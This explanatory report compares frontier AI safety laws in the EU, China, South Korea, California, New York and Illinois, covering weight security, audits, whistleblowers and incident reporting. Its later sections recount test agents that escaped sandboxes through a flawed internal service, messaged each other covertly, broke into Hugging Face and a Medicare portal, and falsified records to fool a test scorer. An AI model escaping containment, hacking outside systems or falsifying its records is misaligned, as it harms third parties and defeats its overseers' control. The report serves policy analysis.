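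The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it may accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. A model could then be on sale for about three weeks before the office has all the test results.

Companies must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those that national security laws require, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. California relies more on publication. The EU's approach lets companies share sensitive details with the AI Office, such as which attacks still work, without revealing them to attackers, but it also makes the public more dependent on the AI Office having the staff and expertise to read what it receives.

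### Watching the model after release

After release, the company has to look for signs that its judgement was wrong. It might collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, or search public forums for evidence of misuse. It must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It can't punish responsible evaluators for publishing their findings, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

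If the company gives the model new tools or abilities that materially undermine its case for release, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also update its report after a serious incident that casts doubt on that case, even if the incident involved a similar model from another developer. Incident reports are due to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

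The Act has no separate rules for AI agents, which can operate other computer systems as well as answer questions. The European Commission says in its general answers on the Act that the rules for general-purpose models cover the models inside agents, and that a model's autonomy and access to tools can be factors in whether it has systemic risk.

### What signing the Code changes

The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have endorsed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Signing therefore makes a company's legal position more predictable but doesn't make the company immune. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that following the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. A formal European standard would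 create one for the duties it covered.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and access to its models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what people expect of frontier developers outside Europe.

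Signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time, but they still have to comply with Article 55. By contrast, a company that abandoned its 2023 pledge to the White House had no further obligation.

### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. The total is a poor guide to how much of the frontier the safety chapter covers, because that chapter only matters to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing it may place almost no burden on several of the others, which are small European firms.

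xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, Meta announced that it would not sign any part of it, according to the French lawyer Khayat. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the level of detail, since Article 55 doesn't mention 20-day tests or risk committees. But the Act does require state-of-the-art evaluation, and any regulator enforcing that requirement would need some idea of what it means.

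DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, aren't on the list either. If they place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, they have to show compliance in the same way as Meta.

### Penalties and dates

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, far more than California's limit of $1 million per violation.

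To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code, which may favour signatories. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Losing the European market would hurt some companies more than a fine. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail.

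The Commission gained these powers in August 2026, a year after the duties began for newly released models. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it wouldn't treat signatories as breaking the law if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment, but that promise has expired. The extra time for older models makes some sense, because their developers can't go back and test them during training. It also means a model released in July 2025 could stay on sale for two years before its provider had to meet these duties.

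In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package delayed some duties, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and policing. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those duties. The main duties on general-purpose models stay much as they were, according to a guide by the law firm CMS (2026). The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so a developer generally answers to the same regulator for its chatbot and for the model inside it.

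### China's checks before launch

China requires many public AI services to pass a government check before they launch. The rules are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

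The company first tests the service, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with documents such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials run their own tests and pass the application to the national office. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies that build on a model that has already been through this process can use a simpler local registration.

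A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lists the 31 risks that the tests cover. They fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable.

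The document also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses anything related to politics.

China's process is stricter than the EU's in that a service can't launch until the regulator accepts its filing. But the two systems mostly assess different things. Chinese regulators check whether a service's answers are acceptable, and many of the forbidden answers are political. Under the EU's Code, companies assess what a model could help someone do once its safeguards are removed. A chatbot could pass the Chinese test by refusing every question about viruses, even if the underlying model could help someone make one.

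The Chinese measures also leave out research and products that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover internal deployment. A national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers the more extreme dangers of weapons and loss of control, but it is non-binding guidance.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. California uses the same figure.

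The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a local representative. These duties resemble the core of Article 55, but South Korea has nothing as detailed as the EU's Code.

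The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. If a company neglects its risk assessment, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The government has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so companies are unlikely to be fined before 2027.

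## What does US law require?

No US federal law requires a developer to test its frontier models for catastrophic risk, secure their weights or publish a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on these matters. All three laws follow the approach California adopted after a stricter bill failed.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, including the shutdown duty, before they began training a model, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The Hill reported that developers would also have had to test a model for safety before releasing it. The bill would have required outside audits and, according to Michigan Public (2024), made companies legally liable for harm their models caused. It also covered firms that supply computing power for training, and it would have created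 a state oversight body, the Board of Frontier Models.

Many of these requirements were milder than they sound. The blogger thezvi, commenting on Newsom's veto message, wrote that the safeguards mostly required a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. But the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models were stricter, because a company couldn't meet them just by writing a policy that promised little.

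Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He thought that "stringent" requirements could burden California's leading AI companies during a global race, and he worried that a law that left out smaller models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 addresses the first concern by imposing lighter duties, but it doesn't address the second by covering more models. If SB 1047 risked giving the public a false sense of security, SB 53 does too.

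After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models. They published their final report in June 2025, and SB 53 put its recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it requires companies to follow a written safety policy and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out the audits, the shutdown duty, the new board and the duties on suppliers of computing power. It also creates no new liability for harm, although victims can still sue under other laws.

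### The framework and how it binds

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to cover ten topics. The framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds, its safeguards, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside evaluators, security for unreleased model weights, incidents, internal governance, technical standards, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

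The final text of SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic but says little about what the approach should be. For example, no provision requires the company to hire an outside evaluator. A company that wrote that it relied entirely on its own staff might look bad, but it would probably be acting legally, because it would arguably have described its approach to outside evaluation.

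The company's choices bind it because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. In the earlier example, a company promised two weeks of outside testing but released its model after three days. California's attorney general could prove the violation with just the release date and the test records, and wouldn't have to show that the model was dangerous or that a careful company would have waited.

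Suppose the company had promised only "appropriate" testing before release. The attorney general would have to show what was appropriate, and the company could argue that three days were enough. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by writing vaguely. Under SB 53, a company that breaks a precise promise risks a penalty as well as embarrassment, so some companies may promise less than they did when their frameworks were voluntary.

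The Act limits this by requiring the company to review its framework at least once a year and to justify changes publicly, which lets outsiders see when a company replaces a firm promise with a weaker one. An honest mistake also doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework, because the Act's good-faith exception covers only what a company says about its safety practices.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

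A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of one. Every developer must include some basic facts, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can include this information in the system card that it would probably have published anyway.

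Companies may black out anything that would expose trade secrets, weaken their cybersecurity, or endanger public safety or national security. They must explain in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Investigators can then ask for it if they later suspect that a company hid bad results.

A model used only inside the company doesn't require a transparency report, but SB 53 does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them.

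This duty is weaker than it appears. The company writes the summary itself, and the Act gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment. The company also must send a summary only if it has made an assessment, and how often and how thoroughly it does so depends largely on its framework.

The Act bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The Act doesn't limit the ban to official filings, so the ban should also cover blog posts and interviews with chief executives. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

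### Whistleblowers

California doesn't send inspectors into AI companies under SB 53, so the attorney general is most likely to learn from employees that a company has broken its promises. The Act bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to keep them quiet. These protections cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company.

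SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague skipped a test may fall outside this group, although California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer if they report a violation. SB 53 does not protect the engineer or the safety team if they go to a journalist.

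A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same even without the report. Courts can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

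Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and they must share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that a report doesn't go to any officer or director it accuses. Sharing the reports makes it harder for senior people to claim later that they never heard of a problem.

### Penalties in California

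Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act, and neither can a competitor that lost customers because it took time to test its models.

The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer. The total could be much higher if a court counted several violations, but the Act has no rule for counting them. For example, a company that goes without a framework for 100 days may have committed one violation or many.

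SB 53's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model and publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The attorney general might be able to use the state's general consumer law instead.

### New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter. It would have banned developers from releasing a model if they determined that it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a billion dollars in damage, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The ban would still have relied on the developer's own judgement. The original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

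Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the Act close to SB 53, added new definitions and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Her objection explains the new definitions better than it explains the lower penalties.

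Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws share most of their definitions.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; universities doing academic research are exempt | Same thresholds |
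| **Framework** | Large developers publish one and follow it | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| **Outside audits** | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| **Regulator** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
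| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits on 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, the attorney general sues for these penalties. New York and Illinois also expressly bar private citizens from suing under their Acts.

New York's main addition is a new regulatory office. It can require further reporting or publication without waiting for the legislature, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. This power helps the rules keep up with a technology that changes quickly, but it does not let the office declare a model too dangerous to release. How much the office adds will depend on who runs it.

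New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the company supplies its names, addresses, main owners and contacts rather than evidence that its model is safe. Large developers must also share the cost of running the system, which gives the regulators some funding of their own.

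The audit is Illinois's most important addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that preceded the final law, has the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including parts the developer redacted for the public, although the developer can require the auditor to read those parts on site and can restrict note-taking.

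The auditor then reports any material departures from the law, recommends improvements, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit like this could catch the company that tested for three days instead of the promised two weeks. It would help much less if a company promised too little in its framework, because the auditor only checks compliance with the Act.

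Illinois's whistleblower rules require an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, all of which California's SB 53 also requires. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, incorrectly says these requirements go beyond California's. California's protection may be stronger, because the engrossed Illinois text lacks SB 53's rule shifting the burden of proof to the employer. New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

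### California prepares for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and when they should lose that status, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, which reproduces the law. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

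SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer may still see an advantage in an audit, because if someone sues over harm from a model, the court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant evidence. The audit doesn't decide the case, so it doesn't give the company immunity.

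AB 1405, which covers auditors more generally, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to a summary of the bill by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. From that date, only registered auditors could sell or carry out the audits the law covers. The public could use the register to report an auditor's misconduct. CIO Dive reported that the law also sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity.

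These laws address a practical problem with any audit duty: few organisations have experience of auditing frontier models, and an audit is worth little if the auditor doesn't understand the models or depends on the developer for future work. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that she saw the Californian laws as a sign of more rules to come.

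Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. California must publish its criteria for verification organisations by the same day, but doesn't have to open its register until a year later. The first auditors in Illinois will therefore have to work out much of the job for themselves.

### What Washington has done

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, it pressures states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. It is difficult to argue that a state frontier safety law conflicts with federal law when Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

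A state could win that argument and keep its law but still lose money for broadband, which might persuade its legislators to give way. So far the funding threat hasn't stopped the three states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after the order, Illinois passed a law with tougher audit rules seven months later, and California then added its two laws on auditors. The order may still have discouraged other states, which would be harder to see.

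The federal government has also sought promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

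The accord at least makes it harder for these companies to argue that outside audits are unworkable. But it is voluntary, like the White House pledges of 2023, and outsiders often couldn't tell which companies had kept those. If a large developer wrote the accord's commitments into its safety framework, though, California's attorney general could penalise it under state law for breaking them.

### One national rule or several state ones

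Supporters of a single national rule point out that a company normally releases the same model across the whole country. If every state wrote its own rules, the strictest state's rules could in effect apply nationwide, although voters in the other 49 had no say in them. Companies would also spend time and money on overlapping paperwork. A serious incident could already require separate reports to three states, with different deadlines. Federal agencies also know more than any state about weapons and foreign cyberattacks, which are among the main dangers these laws address.

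The states reply that Congress hasn't provided a national rule to replace theirs. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and he blamed their failure on special interests that profit from having no regulation. No such federal law exists, though his explanation is a politician's account of his opponents' motives. Similarly, Anthropic preferred a federal law but endorsed California's SB 53 because it expected AI to advance before Washington reached agreement.

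The states have also avoided much of the confusion their critics fear. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to have become a national standard in practice. California and Illinois even allow for a federal standard. California can let a company report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include outside audits comparable to its own.

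This makes the complaint about a patchwork of state laws fairly weak for frontier safety, though it may be much stronger for other kinds of AI law. It could become stronger for frontier safety too, because New York's regulator can add requirements that the other two states don't have, and California may adopt baseline safety standards. A company would then face real differences between the three states' requirements, which are now much the same.

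The two sides disagree more about what a national rule should contain than about whether to have one. Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption, in more than one way. It could set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed. It could set a ceiling, which would stop Illinois from requiring audits if the federal law didn't. Or it could block state laws without replacing them with any federal duties, as a ten-year ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 would have done. Under a ban of that kind, the companies' frameworks would become voluntary again.

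California and Illinois have applied the argument for a single rule within their own borders by barring local governments from making separate rules for frontier developers. The same laws created statewide duties, so a company exempt from a city's rules still had to follow the state's. A federal law could likewise pre-empt state rules while creating national duties. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

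The elections of November 2026 had no immediate effect on these duties. Any bill that the old Congress hasn't passed before the new one sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. California, New York and Illinois also elected governors and attorneys general. The attorneys general may affect how these laws work more than the governors do, because only they can seek the main penalties. Newsom couldn't run for a third term, so his proposals for stronger rules will need the support of his successor as well as the legislature.

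## What do security and incident-reporting duties cover?

Security duties are meant to stop thieves from copying a model and to stop the model from attacking other people's computers while its developer is testing it. Lawmakers wrote most of the security rules to prevent theft, but in the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, models broke into outside computers. Reporting duties apply once something has gone wrong, and in the US they may not cover break-ins of this kind.

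### Guarding the weights

An outside thief has to get through the company's network defences to steal a model's weights, while an engineer who works there may already have permission to open them and only needs to copy them.

Keeping out an amateur costs far less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so a company has to decide whom it is defending against. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security, each based on the strongest attacker the company could probably stop.

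| Level | Strongest attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for an easy target |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers on a top-priority operation |

The EU's Code of Practice has each signatory set its own "Security Goal" instead of assigning it a security level. The goal names the attackers the company intends to stop, which must include insiders and capable outsiders who don't work for a state. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of that part of the Code, defines such outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. That is close to RAND's third level. A signatory must add any other attackers it expects, given what its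 model can do. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, but a developer with one of the world's best models would find it hard to leave them out.

To meet its goal, the company keeps a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypts the weights, limits who can access them and runs background checks on those people. It also monitors its networks for intruders and tests its own defences. It can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The Code treats AI models as possible insider threats, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of other models.

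The company must tell the AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they match recognised guidance. Samwald and colleagues give RAND's report as an example of such guidance. They also exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but it means that when one developer publishes the weights of a strong model, its competitors no longer have to guard their weaker ones.

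SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights and then follow them, but the Act doesn't specify what kind of attacker those practices must stop. A company that aimed for RAND's second level could comply if its framework described its practices honestly. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the same topic. This leaves less room for vague promises, but it also sets no minimum level of security.

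### Why security is easy to postpone

Security controls slow down research. Researchers want to move weights between machines, share them with colleagues and let AI agents install whatever software a task needs, and each control makes one of these harder. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was introducing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". A company only a few months ahead of its rivals will feel the delay immediately.

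The benefit of better security is harder to see. Someone who steals model weights only copies them, so the company may never find out. Its customers and regulators are even less likely to find out. A company can therefore put off improving its security for years without appearing worse off.

A model that escapes from a test should be easier to catch because it leaves traces in the company's own systems. But someone has to read and understand those traces, which took about two months at OpenAI.

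### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could install software through an internal service, and they found flaws in it that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

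The agents then broke into Hugging Face to find something that would help them pass the test. Many had tasks they couldn't solve and kept looking for other ways to succeed. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

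OpenAI's account gives these dates:

- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access.
- 4–5 July: heavy agent activity knocks out the internal software service. The security team opens an incident and closes a known flaw.
- 8 July: OpenAI has rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, but agents find another way out.
- 11 July: agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers.
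- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it.
- 19–20 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them to the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its role.

The staff who handled the outage in early July didn't know what the other team had seen in May, or didn't grasp how much it mattered. They dealt with the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlighted OpenAI's account, from a talk in August, of how it discovered that it was responsible. It had asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

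Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide the best independent evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

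The investigators took no payment and read more than a thousand full transcripts, but they had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they pointed out. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI ran its own investigation, so the evidence about the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had good reason to play down the missed warnings but published an unflattering account anyway.

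### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Other companies have had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during incorrectly set up tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Few of these cases were probably as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

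In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. Australia's federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't opened a criminal investigation.

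### Which duties covered the tests?

No US federal law required OpenAI to contain a model during testing, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's SB 53 was in force, but it would not have required a transparency report for the research model at the centre of the attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally.

SB 53 holds a large developer to what its framework says about internal use. If OpenAI had promised to cut its test models off from the internet completely, it could have broken that promise in the July tests. A promise of "appropriate" isolation would have been much harder to enforce. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

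The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, so it could leave out a model that might do no worse than break into another company's servers. In practice, the same isolation would help against both catastrophes and smaller break-ins, since nobody knows in advance how much damage an escaped agent will do.

The EU's Code comes closer to requiring companies to contain their models. It covers a model's whole life, including development, and calls for signatories to put their models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments where a model can act without affecting anything outside. But the Code's stated reason for the sandboxes is to stop a model from copying out its own weights. A regulator would have to base any duty to protect outsiders on the Code's broader requirement to keep the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control acceptable.

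OpenAI signed the Code, so it had agreed to all of this. Its legal duty was less certain, because the AI Act's exclusion for research models may cover the main model in the attack. The exclusion is less likely to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, whose agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In any case, the European Commission couldn't yet fine anyone in July.

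The Code also requires tests on versions of a model with few safeguards, which makes containment more important. A company therefore runs its riskiest experiments before release, when the public can see the least of its work. The Code directs companies to consider the security risks of giving testers access to these versions, but its sandbox requirement is only a few words long.

### What companies have to report, and how fast

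The reporting rules differ in which events count, when the deadline starts to run and how long the company has.

| Rule | Event | Deadline starts when the company | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Decides that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
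| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovers that risk | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Same | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | Same | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | Same | 15 days |

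The 24-hour rule applies when people are still in danger. If a model has already caused a death and nobody else is at risk, California gives the company the full 15 days to report it. The Code likewise allows more time after a death than after a cyberattack, probably because a cyberattack may still be spreading while the company writes its report.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds:

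1. Someone gains access to the weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

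Under the first item, a foreign government's theft of a company's best model would be reportable only once it had hurt someone. By then, the state would have lost its chance to prepare. Under the EU's Code, the company would have to report the theft within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as anyone has reported, and its known damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic, so only the fourth item might apply. Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and some succeeded on a small scale, which sounds like deception. But Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained their reasons, they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, not a human. OpenAI could therefore argue that they weren't deceiving their developer. It would have more trouble claiming the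 exception for tests, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke tampering with records. The state would also have to show that the agents' behaviour revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would support that claim.

The rules also differ on what happens after the first report. In the US states, a company may correct its report if it learns more. A signatory to the EU's Code must send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and then a final report that analyzes the causes. First explanations are often wrong or incomplete. In July, for example, OpenAI said that its agents had been trying to get the test's solutions, but the outside investigators concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

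### The Medicare case under each rule

The table shows the deadline each of these rules would have set if it had applied to the Medicare breach, with the Australian government in the regulator's place. It uses 18 June as the date of access, August as the month OpenAI discovered it, and 10 September as the date OpenAI told the government. Because the exact day of discovery makes a difference, the table gives deadlines for the earliest and latest possible dates in August.

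| Rule | Would the breach count? | Deadline if discovered on 1 August | Deadline if discovered on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September | Only if OpenAI discovered it on or after 26 August |
| New York, 72 hours | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| EU Code, 5 days | Yes, if the breach was "serious" | 6 August | 5 September | No |

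The US definition is the larger obstacle. Nobody died or was hurt in the Medicare breach, and the known damage was small. Even with a one-hour deadline, California's and New York's rules wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it unless the agent also deceived the company in a way that revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

The EU's Code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so it fits the case much better. A company could still argue that a break-in with minor effects wasn't serious. A regulator could reply that an AI agent had entered a government health system and its developer had taken weeks to notice. If the only harm was a violation of people's rights, such as through access to their personal data, the 15-day limit would apply instead.

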